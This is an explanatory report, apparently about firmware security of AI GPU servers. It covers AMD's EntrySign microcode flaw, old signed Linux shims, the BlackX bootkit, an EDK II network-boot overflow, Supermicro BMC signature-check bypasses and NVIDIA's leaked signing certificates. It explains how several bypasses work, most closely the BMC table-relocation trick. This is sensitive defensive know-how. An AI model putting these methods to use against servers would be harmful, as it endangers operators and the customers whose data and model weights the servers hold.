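An attacker needs administrator rights on the host machine, outside any virtual machine. A cloud customer who rents a virtual machine doesn't have them, but the cloud company does, as does an intruder who has taken over the host. This matters most for SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's virtual machine even from the host's administrator. AMD confirmed that malicious microcode could break that protection.

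Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) covers CVE-2024-36347, a related vulnerability with wider effects. Malicious microcode could make ordinary instructions behave incorrectly and expose privileged data, even on systems that don't use confidential computing.

AMD's bulletin lists the EPYC 7001, 7002, 7003, 9004, 9005 and 4004 server processors as affected. Google's first advisory covered only Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 in April 2025. Nspace and spq (2025), members of the Google team, also said in their talk *EntrySign* that the attack worked on all AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5.

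To demonstrate the flaw without helping attackers, Google published a microcode patch that makes the processor's random number instruction always return 4. The patch also marks the result as invalid, so correctly written software would ignore it. According to the server maker MiTAC's advisory *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), AMD had received no reports of real attacks.

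Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. Google and AMD planned to keep the flaw secret until February, but in January ASUS mentioned the fix in the notes for a new firmware version. Tavis Ormandy of the Google team noticed the mention, and ASUS removed it within about a day. Google and AMD made the flaw public on 3 February 2025, but Google withheld the technical details until 5 March to give operators time to update.

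The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. A separate security processor inside the chip installs the new check before the main cores can load a forged patch. Confidential computing customers can check the processor's attestation report to see whether the fix is active, without trusting the host.

Server owners have to get the fix from their motherboard's manufacturer. *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the Linux distribution Ubuntu, says that an operating system update can't fully repair the flaw and that owners need new UEFI firmware. Without it, the processor can't verify AMD's newer patches, which use a different signature format. Recent versions of Linux detect this and instead load the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. A server without the new firmware therefore stays open to forged microcode and misses AMD's later microcode fixes.

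## Signed boot software that stayed trusted after flaws were known

PKfail and EntrySign let attackers produce new signatures that a machine would accept. Attackers can also use an old, properly signed file with a known flaw, because Secure Boot keeps running the file until someone revokes it. In 2026 researchers reported eleven such files, and Kaspersky described a spying campaign against diplomats in Central Asia that relied on other such files.

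### Eleven forgotten boot loaders

On most PCs and servers, Secure Boot's allowed list includes a Microsoft certificate for other companies' boot software. Linux distributions ask Microsoft to sign a shim, a small boot loader that contains the distribution's own public key, so that they can start on these machines without sending Microsoft every new version. The shim uses that key to verify the next program, usually a larger boot loader called GRUB 2, which starts Linux. A machine that accepts the shim therefore also accepts whatever the distribution has signed with the matching private key.

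ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, published in July 2026, describes eleven shims that an attacker could use to bypass Secure Boot. All are version 0.9 or older. Some have flaws of their own, but the old programs they trust add many more. *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the example of Oracle Linux, whose shim trusts a copy of GRUB 2 with a flaw from 2015. The firmware correctly verifies Microsoft's signature on the shim, and the shim correctly verifies GRUB 2, but GRUB 2 then loads an unsigned program.

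Six of the shims listed in CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) belong to Linux distributions, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2. Others come from tools for wiping disks, diagnosing faults and managing office PCs, and one is from an exam system run by Finland's Matriculation Examination Board.

An attacker who already has administrator rights, or can otherwise change what a machine starts, can copy the shim onto it even if the owner has none of these products. A GPU server that trusts Microsoft's third-party certificate would run the Finnish exam board's shim just as a school laptop would. The attacker can then run code before the operating system and most security products start. That code can survive restarts and sometimes a reinstallation of the operating system.

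Hardware makers had trouble saying whether this affected them. AMI told the CERT Coordination Center that its firmware doesn't contain the shims but will run them, because it includes Microsoft's certificate. Gigabyte said that its products are not susceptible, but later in the same statement said that systems without an updated forbidden list may be. The second answer is correct, and the centre lists both companies as affected. It lists the status of 34 of the 38 organisations as unknown, including the server makers Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Supermicro.

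The shims stayed trusted because several companies had made their own versions and often didn't adopt the main shim project's fixes, and because the old files were never added to the forbidden list. Since version 15.3, shims have supported Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which gives boot programs a security version number and rejects those below a minimum. Older shims lack this check, so they don't enforce the minimum.

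There may well be more such shims. Mascellino reports that a public catalogue of shims submitted for signing goes back only to 2017, and nobody knows how many older ones are still in circulation.

### Why the certificates' expiry didn't help

Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates reached their expiry dates in 2026. The certificate used to verify the eleven shims was due to expire in June, and the one used to verify Windows' own boot software expired on 19 October.

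This doesn't stop a machine from running the old files, because UEFI firmware ignores the expiry date, as it did with PKfail's expired test certificate. If firmware enforced the date, a great many computers would fail to start at once, and an attacker could still get around the check by setting the clock back.

The expiry matters more for new software. Microsoft has to sign new boot loaders under newer certificates, and a machine accepts them only if those certificates are on its allowed list. A server that never receives the newer certificates should keep starting the software it already has and accepting the vulnerable files, but it will reject a boot loader signed only under a newer certificate, even if that boot loader contains a security fix.

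### BlackX

A bootkit is malware that runs before the operating system. In October 2026, Kaspersky described one called BlackX, which attackers had used early that year against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), Kaspersky suspects APT41, a group linked to the Chinese state.

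The attackers broke into the networks by other means and gained administrator rights before installing BlackX. They used it to keep their access and weaken the machines' security software.

BlackX exploits Baton Drop, a flaw in older versions of the program that starts Windows. Microsoft fixed the flaw years ago, but the attack can work even on computers with the fix installed. The fix adds a new start-up program without blocking the old one, so attackers could supply an old copy and the firmware would accept Microsoft's signature on it. This rolls back one file and leaves the rest of Windows up to date.

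To close the gap, administrators have to take further steps by hand, such as adding the 2011 Windows certificate to the forbidden list. Kaspersky's researchers found that the attackers were relying on organisations that hadn't done so, and noted that the certificate's expiry in October made no difference to those organisations' machines.

Baton Drop was already well known. BlackLotus, a bootkit that criminals began advertising in late 2022, used the same flaw, and ESET confirmed in March 2023 that the bootkit was real. The Hacker News describes BlackX as an updated version of BlackLotus, but Kaspersky's researchers call it a copycat. Kaspersky's description seems more likely, since the BlackLotus source code has never been public. The researchers think the group took the time to work out how BlackLotus functioned because it expected few organisations to have completed the manual steps.

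### What it costs to revoke a boot file

ESET reported the eleven shims to the CERT Coordination Center on 16 February 2026. The parties set the revocation for 19 May, then postponed it. Microsoft added the shims to its forbidden list on 9 June, almost four months after the report. This was faster than the response to Baton Drop, whose full fix still had to be applied manually three years after BlackLotus.

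Revoking the 2011 Windows certificate can break more than revoking the shims. Microsoft blocked the shims by listing eleven hashes, each of which blocks exactly one file. Someone with an old Red Hat 7.2 installation disc may find that it no longer starts with Secure Boot on, but few people will notice. Revoking the certificate blocks everything signed under it, including older boot programs on recovery drives, installation discs and computers. This is probably why Microsoft left that decision to administrators.

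A machine that rejects its own boot loader can't start the operating system to repair the mistake. Someone has to go into the firmware settings, which on a server usually means using the BMC. The CERT Coordination Center therefore advises administrators to test each revocation before deploying it widely, and to update the boot programs and the allowed list before applying the forbidden list. Doing this in the wrong order could stop every machine in a cluster of identical servers at its next restart.

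Microsoft could in principle have listed each vulnerable Windows boot program by its hash, which would break less. The difficulty is storage. The forbidden list is in a small area of flash memory on the motherboard, and each entry takes 32 bytes for the hash and 16 for an identifier of whoever added it. The eleven shims need

$$11 \times (32 + 16) = 528 \text{ bytes},$$

which is easy to fit in. A thousand entries would need 48 kilobytes, probably more than many machines have set aside, and Windows has had a great many builds over the years. Version numbers avoid this problem, since one minimum can rule out every older build. SBAT does this for shims and the programs they start, and Microsoft has a similar system for its own boot software. Both depend on the machine having software that enforces the minimum, and the CERT Coordination Center warns that support varies with the firmware.

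Machines also receive the forbidden list by different routes. Windows computers should get the June revocations automatically, but Mascellino notes that Linux users have to fetch them through the Linux Vendor Firmware Service. Gigabyte also plans to include the new list in future firmware. Two servers of the same model can therefore have different lists, depending on what their operators installed and when. An operator who wants to know which files a cluster will reject has to read the list on every machine.

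It is harder to find out whether anyone has already used one of the shims in an attack. ESET decided not to publish the usual signs of infection, because legitimate software put the same files on possibly thousands of computers that nobody has attacked. But finding one of these files on a Linux server that never ran any of the listed products would be a good reason to investigate.

### The network-boot flaw in EDK II

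Revocation can block a bad boot loader because the firmware checks the revocation list before running it, but revocation doesn't help when the flaw is in the firmware itself. This became a problem for much of the server industry in October 2026, when TianoCore, an open-source firmware project, disclosed the flaw CVE-2026-97631.

The flaw is in EDK II, TianoCore's code for building UEFI firmware. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, writes that nearly every firmware supplier builds on it, including AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. The affected part lets a computer load its operating system over the network through PXE. Operators of large clusters often start or reinstall servers this way to avoid preparing a disk for each of thousands of identical machines.

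Quarkslab, a security company that had earlier found other flaws in the same code, describes how a network boot normally works. The firmware contacts the network to get an address and find a boot server. It then downloads a boot program, verifies its signature if Secure Boot is on, and runs it.

During this exchange, other machines may send back error messages, and the firmware stores them in a space of fixed size. The code doesn't properly check how long a message is, so an oversized one overwrites the memory next to it. An attacker can use this to run code inside the firmware before it checks a signature. Kershaw points out that the firmware at this stage has none of the protections that make such overflows harder to exploit in modern operating systems.

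Unlike the shims and BlackX, this flaw doesn't require an attacker to have a password or any rights on the server. But according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the attacker must be able to reach the server over the network during the short time when it is starting that way, and must know exactly which firmware build it runs. Without knowing the build, the attacker can only crash the machine and stop it from starting.

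Neither requirement does much to protect a cluster. An intruder who controls one server on the network used for installation can wait for the others to restart. If the servers are identical, the intruder can read the firmware build from the compromised one, and an attack that works on one machine should work on the rest.

Google's researchers showed in a laboratory that the attack could defeat Secure Boot. Their code switched off the signature checks in the running firmware, which then loaded an unsigned operating system "without complaint", as the Google engineer Dan Holmes-Mitra put it. Secure Boot still appeared to be on. Boot Guard wouldn't have prevented this, because the attack changed only the copy of the firmware in memory and left the maker's own firmware on the flash chip.

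In *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), ThreatRoundup said it had seen no reports of real attacks by 2 December, although exploit code was reportedly public. TianoCore rates the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity. Baton Drop scores only 4.4, yet spies used it against government offices, so an operator who fixes flaws strictly in order of score could easily leave the one used in attacks unpatched.

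### How two AI systems found it

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. Before passing a finding to an engineer, the system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the code. Anthropic found the same flaw in early September. Its *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) attributes the discovery to an internal research model. The Hacker News adds that the model worked from the source code alone. The model also wrote a fix, tests and rules for detecting attacks, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending the fix to the EDK II maintainers.

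Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and others had fuzzed it (fed it large numbers of malformed inputs), all without finding the flaw. In January 2024, Quarkslab disclosed nine flaws in the same package under the name PixieFail, but the fuzzing that followed also missed this one. The package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, although most servers depend on EDK II.

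If two companies found the same flaw within about four months of each other, other people with capable models could have found it too. That makes the time between discovery and repair more dangerous than it used to be.

Early reports differ on the flaw's age and reach. Kershaw calls it 16 years old, counting from the 2010 code that carried it into IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol. Google and Anthropic traced the original mistake to April 2008. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) describes the affected software as a specific development build from 14 September 2026. TianoCore probably confirmed the flaw in versions up to that date, not just in that build, because Faisal reports that every EDK II release before the fix contains it.

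### Why the fix arrives model by model

The flaw was supposed to stay secret until January 2027 so that hardware makers could prepare updates. But according to Kershaw, AMI published its proposed fix on a public site in September. Anyone who read the fix could see which mistake it corrected, so attackers could work on the flaw while servers had no update.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
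| May 2026 | Google finds the flaw | The Hacker News |
| Early September | Anthropic finds it | The Hacker News |
| September | AMI's proposed fix appears in public | Kershaw |
| 15 October | EDK II adopts the fix | AIAIAI.FYI |
| 22 October | TianoCore publishes its advisory | The Hacker News |
| 11–13 November | Dates of HPE's first listed firmware with the fix | AIAIAI.FYI |

The two entries on the fix come from the news site AIAIAI.FYI, whose *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) summarizes a report by The Hacker News.

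A fix to EDK II reaches a server only through a firmware update from the server's maker. A supplier such as AMI first has to add the fix to its own firmware kit. The server maker then has to combine that kit with the code for each motherboard, test the result and sign it. Every model has its own image, so TianoCore can't send everyone a single file. The operator then has to install the new firmware, which normally means restarting the server. Anthropic expects the whole process to take months.

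Until then, the old firmware passes every signature check. Even after the update, a server without protection against rollback would accept it again.

In the meantime, operators can turn off network boot on servers that don't need it. For servers that do, operators can keep the installation network separate from the one that carries customers' work, so fewer machines can send data to a server while it starts. Some servers will need these precautions for as long as they are in use. The security researcher HD Moore, whom Kershaw cites, expects the flaw to remain indefinitely in systems whose makers no longer support them.

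## Supermicro server controllers that accepted altered firmware

The BMCs in many Supermicro servers checked the signature on new BMC firmware but could still approve a file that contained an attacker's code. The attacker didn't need a signing key, because the file reused a signature that Supermicro had made for genuine firmware. The EDK II flaw, by contrast, lets an attacker run code before a server has checked any signature. Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes, from January 2025 to January 2026, to fully correct the BMC flaw.

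Supermicro sells a lot of AI hardware. In November 2025 it reported more than $13 billion in orders for systems with NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and it expected revenue of at least $36 billion for the financial year ending in June 2026. Supermicro (2026) reported sales of $11.1 billion for the last quarter of that year, almost twice as much as a year earlier.

Neither figure shows how many GPU servers have an affected board. The list Supermicro published with the final fixes has about 120 entries, from its X11 to its X14 generations, but it doesn't include the servers that use them. Some of those servers almost certainly have GPUs, because Supermicro usually puts a G in the names of boards for GPU servers, and the list includes the X12DPG-OA6, the H13DSG-OM and the X14DBG-GD. Tenable's *CVE-2024-10237* (2025) reproduces the official record of the first flaw, which lists the X12DPG-OA6.

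### What an attacker gains from a BMC

One BMC login lets an administrator use the server's screen and keyboard, switch the power on and off, update firmware and start the server from a remote disk image. HD Moore of the network security company runZero listed these functions in *Lights Out*, a Black Hat conference talk (Moore, 2026). An attacker with the same login could restart a GPU server into their own operating system and copy model weights from any unencrypted drive.

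Shadowserver, which tracks exposed systems on the internet, says a BMC has nearly complete control of a server's memory, power and storage. Memory is the hardest of these to reach. Researchers read a running server's memory through one of HPE's BMCs in 2019, but Moore found this harder on the BMC chips that Supermicro uses. An attacker would first have to change protected settings and restart the server, and the main processor's memory protection could still block the attempt.

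Altered BMC firmware is more dangerous than a stolen password because it survives reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing the disks. It is stored on a separate flash chip that the operating system never writes to. Updating the BMC may not remove it either. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found on HPE's BMCs in 2021, which faked firmware upgrades and remained installed.

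An intruder with an administrator's password can do a lot of harm, but a working signature check should stop them from installing their own firmware, and they lose access when someone changes the password.

### A signature check that relied on the uploaded file

In *Broken Trust* (2025), Anton Ivanov of Binarly describes the signature check in three steps. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the uploaded file. It then reads a table, also in the uploaded file, that lists the regions the signature covers. Finally, it joins those regions, hashes the result and verifies the signature against the hash.

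The table was the weak point. A simplified file with three regions shows why:

| Region | Supermicro's file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Table | Lists regions 1 and 2 as signed | Lists the contents of region 3 as signed |
| 2. Program that the BMC runs | Genuine program | Attacker's program |
| 3. Spare space | Empty | Copies of the genuine table and program |

Call the genuine table *T* and the genuine program *P*. Supermicro's signature covers

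$$H(T \parallel P),$$

where ∥ means that one follows directly after the other. When the BMC receives the altered file, it reads the attacker's table, goes to region 3, finds *T* and *P* there and computes exactly the same hash. The signature verifies. The BMC then copies the whole file to its flash chip, and at the next start it runs the attacker's program from region 2.

The attacker hasn't changed anything that Supermicro signed. The flaw was that the BMC followed the table before verifying it. The BMC could have hashed the entire file instead, or taken the list of regions from the firmware it was already running. Boot Guard avoids this flaw by verifying each manifest before using its contents.

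Matrosov and Pagani's *Signed and Dangerous* classifies this as a fault in the verification logic, separate from leaked keys. A new signing key wouldn't have fixed it, because an attacker could have used the same method to move content signed with the new key.

### Three rounds of fixes

Supermicro has published five identifiers for variants of the fault. Binarly demonstrated each variant on one of two boards:

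| Made public | Flaw | Board | How it relates to earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | X12STW-F | The original flaw |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | X12STW-F | Bypasses the fix for CVE-2024-10237 |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | X13SEM-F | Same fault in another version of the check |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | X12STW-F | Bypasses the fix for CVE-2025-7937 |
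| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | X13SEM-F | Bypasses the fix for CVE-2025-6198 |

Supermicro credited the original discovery to Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security research team. Tereshkin also reported two overflow flaws in the code that reads an uploaded file. These flaws could let a malformed file run code on the BMC without passing the signature check.

After the first fix, the BMC rejected any table that listed regions in unapproved places or marked the wrong regions as signed. In the simplified file, the table could no longer point to region 3. But the BMC still searched the file for the table and used the first one it found. Ivanov put a new table ahead of the genuine one and gathered all the signed content in a place still on the approved list. The BMC hashed that content, accepted the file and installed Ivanov's boot loader.

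Ivanov then looked at the X13SEM-F, which had the original fault even though its design seemed stronger. The table has a fixed position on this board, so an attacker can't insert another one ahead of it. The check also ran in OP-TEE, a protected environment separate from the BMC's main operating system, but it still hashed whatever the table listed. In January, Supermicro had listed this board as fixed from version 01.03.38, but Binarly found the fault in the later version 01.03.47.

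The X13SEM-F also has a root-of-trust feature that checks the BMC's firmware whenever the BMC starts, but Ivanov found that it verified only the boot loader and not the Linux kernel that runs next. A BMC with an altered kernel therefore started normally. Ivanov argued that any single check can fail, noting that Supermicro had defended its BMC test key by pointing to an additional check with production keys.

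In its fixes for the September flaws, Supermicro tried to make the BMC hash the table it had just read. The table had to be in its standard location and contain an entry covering that location. But neither fix required the entry to cover the whole table, so a one-byte entry was enough. On the X12STW-F, the entry didn't have to count as signed, so the BMC left the attacker's table out of the hash entirely. On that board, Supermicro had also removed the first fix's restrictions, so an attacker could again list regions anywhere.

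As a further safeguard, the X12STW-F compared the table with a separate list of the file's parts. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* explains that this didn't help because the list was also in the uploaded file, so an attacker could edit both.

Binarly reported the two new bypasses on 16 October 2025. Supermicro confirmed them eight days later and published the final fixes in January 2026. On the X12STW-F, the BMC must now read the same table that goes into the hash, and that table must be hashed at its full size and marked as signed. On the X13SEM-F, the table may list regions at only two starting points. Together with the limit on the file's size, this prevents an attacker from moving the table or the important programs out of the hash. In the simplified file, the BMC would now have to hash the attacker's table, so the hash would no longer match and the BMC would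 reject the file.

Ivanov (2026) reviewed the new code in *Have you patched?* and concluded that it stops every attack that depends on moving regions around. This is good evidence because Ivanov had broken the two previous fixes. But the review covers two boards, and owners of the other products on Supermicro's list have to assume that their firmware received equivalent changes.

### What the final fixes leave open

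One of Ivanov's two reservations was that Supermicro kept the same signing keys. The latest firmware for both boards uses the same public key as earlier versions, so every old, vulnerable image still has a valid signature.

This had already been a problem on the X13SEM-F, which allowed rollback. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that the board accepted version 01.03.47 even after the September fix, so an attacker could have brought back the older fault. The final fixes block this, but only because the old images have regions in places that the new rules forbid. (The change of layout is probably also why Supermicro says that some boards need a transitional version before the final one.)

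Layout rules are a fragile way to prevent rollback, because the old images would work again if Supermicro relaxed the current rules, and it already removed one set between its first and second fixes. Changing the keys or adding a minimum version number would protect the boards more reliably.

The other reservation is that the X13SEM-F runs the new check in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of OP-TEE. Ivanov could not see why Supermicro put it there. An attacker with full control of that operating system could switch off the check and install altered firmware as before.

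An administrator's password doesn't automatically give that much control, but Moore describes a way to gain it. Some BMCs let an administrator restore settings from an unsigned backup file, so an attacker can prepare a backup that runs their own commands whenever the BMC starts. The Black Hat slides leave out the vendor's name, but *Lights Out*, the DEF CON version of the talk (Moore, 2026), connects the finding with Supermicro. If the method works on boards with the final fixes, an attacker with an administrator's password could use it to reach the check that Ivanov was worried about. They might not need to, since the altered settings survive a restart without any change to the firmware.

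### The severity scores and what they assume

Supermicro has said with each disclosure that it knows of no malicious use of these flaws. CISA also recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-12007. These statements are less reassuring about a few targeted attacks than about widespread ones, because a BMC that accepts altered firmware reports no failed check. A BMC also reports its own firmware version, so malicious firmware can report whatever version an administrator expects.

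All five flaws have a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which assumes an attacker who can reach the BMC over the network and already has administrator rights. Supermicro does not acknowledge the limits of that assumption, but Binarly (2025) explains that administrator rights on the server's own operating system are also enough, without a BMC password. CISA scored CVE-2025-12007 at 8.4 in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), assuming local access to the server and no special rights.

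Supermicro's assumption about the privileges an attacker needs is closer to what Binarly describes, but its score leaves out attacks through the server's operating system. CISA's score covers an attacker on the server, but CISA seems to underestimate the privileges they need.

Binarly also describes an attack that fits neither score, in which the attacker needs no rights and instead tricks an administrator into installing an altered file. The administrator can prevent this by comparing the file's hash with the one Supermicro publishes. The hash covers the whole file, including the table, so moving the contents around changes it. The comparison doesn't help against an attacker who installs the file themselves.

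### How hard administrator access is to get

runZero's survey gives the best available evidence on this. Moore's team scanned the public internet for BMCs and similar management devices, and ran the same tests on a sample of corporate networks:

| Measure | Public internet | Corporate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Exploitable without a password, using flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
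| Exploitable without a password, including runZero's findings | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Reveal a password hash to anyone who asks | 18.6% | 47.4% |

About 27,800 of the internet devices were decoys that security researchers and companies set up to attract attackers, and Moore left them in the total. Without them, the internet share rises from 22.9% to about 29%, almost the same as on corporate networks.

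The last row comes from IPMI, a standard for managing servers. The login procedure in version 2.0, which dates from 2004, makes the BMC send a value calculated from the account's password before the caller has authenticated. An attacker can save that value and test guesses on their own computer, where wrong guesses don't lock the account. The flaw has been public since 2013, but the standard requires this behaviour, so vendors can't remove it without breaking compatibility.

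Strong passwords would make the guessing impractical, but factory passwords are often too weak. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava could recover the unique factory passwords of modern Supermicro and HPE hardware within an hour.

Published counts of exposed BMCs vary widely. Moore's slides give both 82,455 and 83,659, while Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports Lava's count of 36,872. Lava probably counted only devices that respond to IPMI, since Moore's scan found a similar number of those, about 40,600. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives the highest share of vulnerable devices, 54% of 86,000, but that figure includes flaws an attacker can use only after logging in.

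The survey covers dozens of vendors and doesn't give a separate rate for Supermicro. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Supermicro as an affected vendor, and nine of the team's 123 confirmed findings are in Supermicro products. The DEF CON slides list one flaw that bypasses the login on Supermicro BMCs and another that gives an ordinary account administrator rights. An earlier Supermicro flaw, CVE-2024-36435, could let someone run code on the BMC without an account. runZero's *Latest Supermicro BMC vulnerabilities* gives its score as 9.8.

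The share of internet devices that an attacker could exploit without a password rose more than tenfold because one team spent a few weeks searching firmware from 40 vendors with several language models. Attackers could run the same kind of search, and they already target BMCs. In June 2025, CISA listed a login bypass in AMI's BMC firmware as exploited, according to runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*.

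So requiring administrator rights does little to protect a BMC that strangers can reach, which makes Binarly's bypasses more serious than their score suggests. Moore found that attackers could often go from no access to full control of a BMC's operating system, but that getting into its firmware was much harder. On Supermicro boards without the final fixes, the bypasses let attackers get into the firmware too.

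A well-run AI cluster should be harder to attack than the average device in the survey. Supermicro's *BMC/IPMI Security Vulnerability* calls it industry best practice to keep BMCs on an isolated private network, which makes them unreachable from the internet. Moore also recommends turning IPMI off where possible and giving each BMC its own network segment, so that an intruder who controls one can't attack the rest.

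An isolated BMC can still be reached from the server itself. Many BMCs have an internal connection to the server's operating system that grants administrator rights without a password. On a server used only by its owner, an attacker would first have to take over the operating system. But some cloud companies rent out whole servers, which gives the customer full control of the operating system. Moore notes that such providers switch the internal connection off. If a provider left it on with vulnerable Supermicro firmware, one customer could install altered BMC firmware that would still be running when the next customer rented the machine.

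## NVIDIA's stolen certificates and the firmware on its accelerators

An attacker who alters a server's BMC firmware controls the machine around the GPUs, but the GPUs run their own firmware, which NVIDIA signs. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA and published two of the company's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Criminals soon used the keys to sign malware as NVIDIA. The keys were for Windows programs and drivers, and there is no public evidence that a key for data-centre GPU firmware has leaked.

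### What the group took and published

Lapsus$ claimed to have had administrator access to NVIDIA's systems for about a week and to have copied 1 terabyte of data. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), the group listed hardware schematics, driver source code, firmware, private tools and "everything about Falcon", a security technology inside NVIDIA's GPUs. It released 20 gigabytes as proof. NVIDIA confirmed less, saying in a statement in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and was leaking it online.

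The group said it had information on Lite Hash Rate, a feature that slows some GeForce graphics cards when they are used to mine cryptocurrency, and it released a tool that supposedly bypassed the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets* reports that on 1 March the group also told NVIDIA to make its drivers open source permanently. The deadline was 4 March. According to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022), the group then moved on to leaking Samsung source code and gave few updates about NVIDIA.

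The two certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018. Within days, researchers found them on Mimikatz, a program for stealing passwords, and on several remote-control programs.

A ransomware group used one of them later that year. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) describes a malicious driver that shuts down security products so that ransomware can run. Sophos links it to the group behind the Cuba ransomware. It found eleven versions of the driver from July to October 2022. One had NVIDIA's signature, three had signatures from Chinese companies, and seven had a signature from Microsoft's own driver programme, so the group clearly had other ways to get a driver signed besides the NVIDIA certificate.

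### Why Windows accepted expired certificates

Windows normally blocks unsigned drivers because drivers run in the kernel, its most privileged part. As in the ShadowHammer case, it also normally rejects a signature from an expired certificate if the signature has no time stamp.

From version 1607 of Windows 10, Microsoft required new drivers to go through its own signing portal. But it still allowed drivers signed with a certificate issued before 29 July 2015 by an authority in its older "cross-signed" programme (Microsoft, 2016). Both NVIDIA certificates were issued before that date. Bill Demirkapi, a security researcher at Zoom, explained in ITPro's article that Windows accepted such certificates without a time stamp, even if they had expired.

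This rule was weak because it depended on when an authority had issued the certificate, not on when the driver was signed. Without a time stamp, Windows could not tell newly signed malware from a real NVIDIA driver signed in 2013. The 2022 news report on the certificates describes the danger as mainly affecting older Windows systems, but Microsoft's exception also applied to Windows 10.

Revoking the NVIDIA certificate helped only partly. According to Sophos, it had already been revoked when the September version of the driver appeared. But Windows doesn't check whether a driver's certificate has been revoked, as Demirkapi had shown in a conference talk. Microsoft instead blocks bad drivers through a list it sends out with security updates, so a computer's protection probably depended on whether its list had the right entry.

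Microsoft closed the exception four years after the theft. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) announced that Windows would stop trusting cross-signed drivers by default, except for a list of reputable ones. The old programme had left driver makers to guard their own private keys, which Waxman acknowledges led to abuse and theft. The change started with the April 2026 update for recent versions of Windows 11 and for Windows Server 2025.

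Some computers will still accept these drivers. Before enforcing the new policy, Windows monitors which drivers a machine loads, for at least 100 hours of use and two or three restarts. If it detects a driver that the policy would block, it leaves the policy off and starts monitoring again. A computer that depends on a single old driver can therefore run without the policy indefinitely.

### How a data-centre GPU starts

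A GPU accepts firmware only if NVIDIA has signed it with a separate firmware key. Several small processors inside the chip check the signature, and they don't use Windows' list of trusted authorities.

Many of these processors are Falcon cores, the technology the thieves boasted about. Kernel documentation archived by Openwall (2025) describes them as microcontrollers that handle start-up, power management and secure firmware tasks. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes a program in the card's own ROM that NVIDIA's GPUs relied on up to the Ampere generation of 2020. After each reset, this program verifies the firmware for the other small processors before loading it.

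The H100, from the following generation, has a longer chain. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out most of it while studying NVIDIA's version of confidential computing. They intercepted the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the GPU, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents, a conference talk and an NVIDIA engineer's forum posts. The order is as follows:

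1. If the board has an external root-of-trust chip, a Microchip CEC1736, that chip verifies the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
2. The FSP's boot ROM verifies the same firmware again, and the FSP starts.
3. NVIDIA's driver, running on the server's main processor, puts two more pieces of firmware into ordinary system memory. One is a small starter program and the other is the resource manager, which will control the GPU.
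4. The driver tells the FSP where to find the starter program and sends its hash, signature and public key. The FSP copies the program, verifies the signature and lets the program run.
5. The starter program copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP).
6. The GSP starts SEC2, a processor that decrypts and verifies data arriving from the customer's virtual machine.

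In steps 4 and 5, the GPU makes its own copy of each file before checking it. An attacker who controls the server can change the original in system memory at any time, but the GPU no longer depends on the original once it has the copy. Step 4 is also safe only if the FSP compares the public key with something already in the chip, since an attacker could otherwise send their own key and signature. Outsiders can't observe that comparison because it happens inside the GPU.

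The two checks on the FSP's firmware protect against a fault in either chip, but they may not protect against a leaked key. If both checks rely on the same key, a thief could use it to sign firmware that passes both.

Much of the GPU's firmware, including the starter program and the resource manager, normally ships with NVIDIA's driver instead of being stored on the card, and the server sends it to the GPU during start-up. An operator who reviews firmware updates but routinely installs new drivers will therefore install new GPU firmware without reviewing it. A malicious resource manager would be easier to remove than altered BMC firmware, though. Installing a clean driver and resetting the GPU should be enough, unless the attacker had also changed what is stored on the card.

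### What outsiders can't inspect

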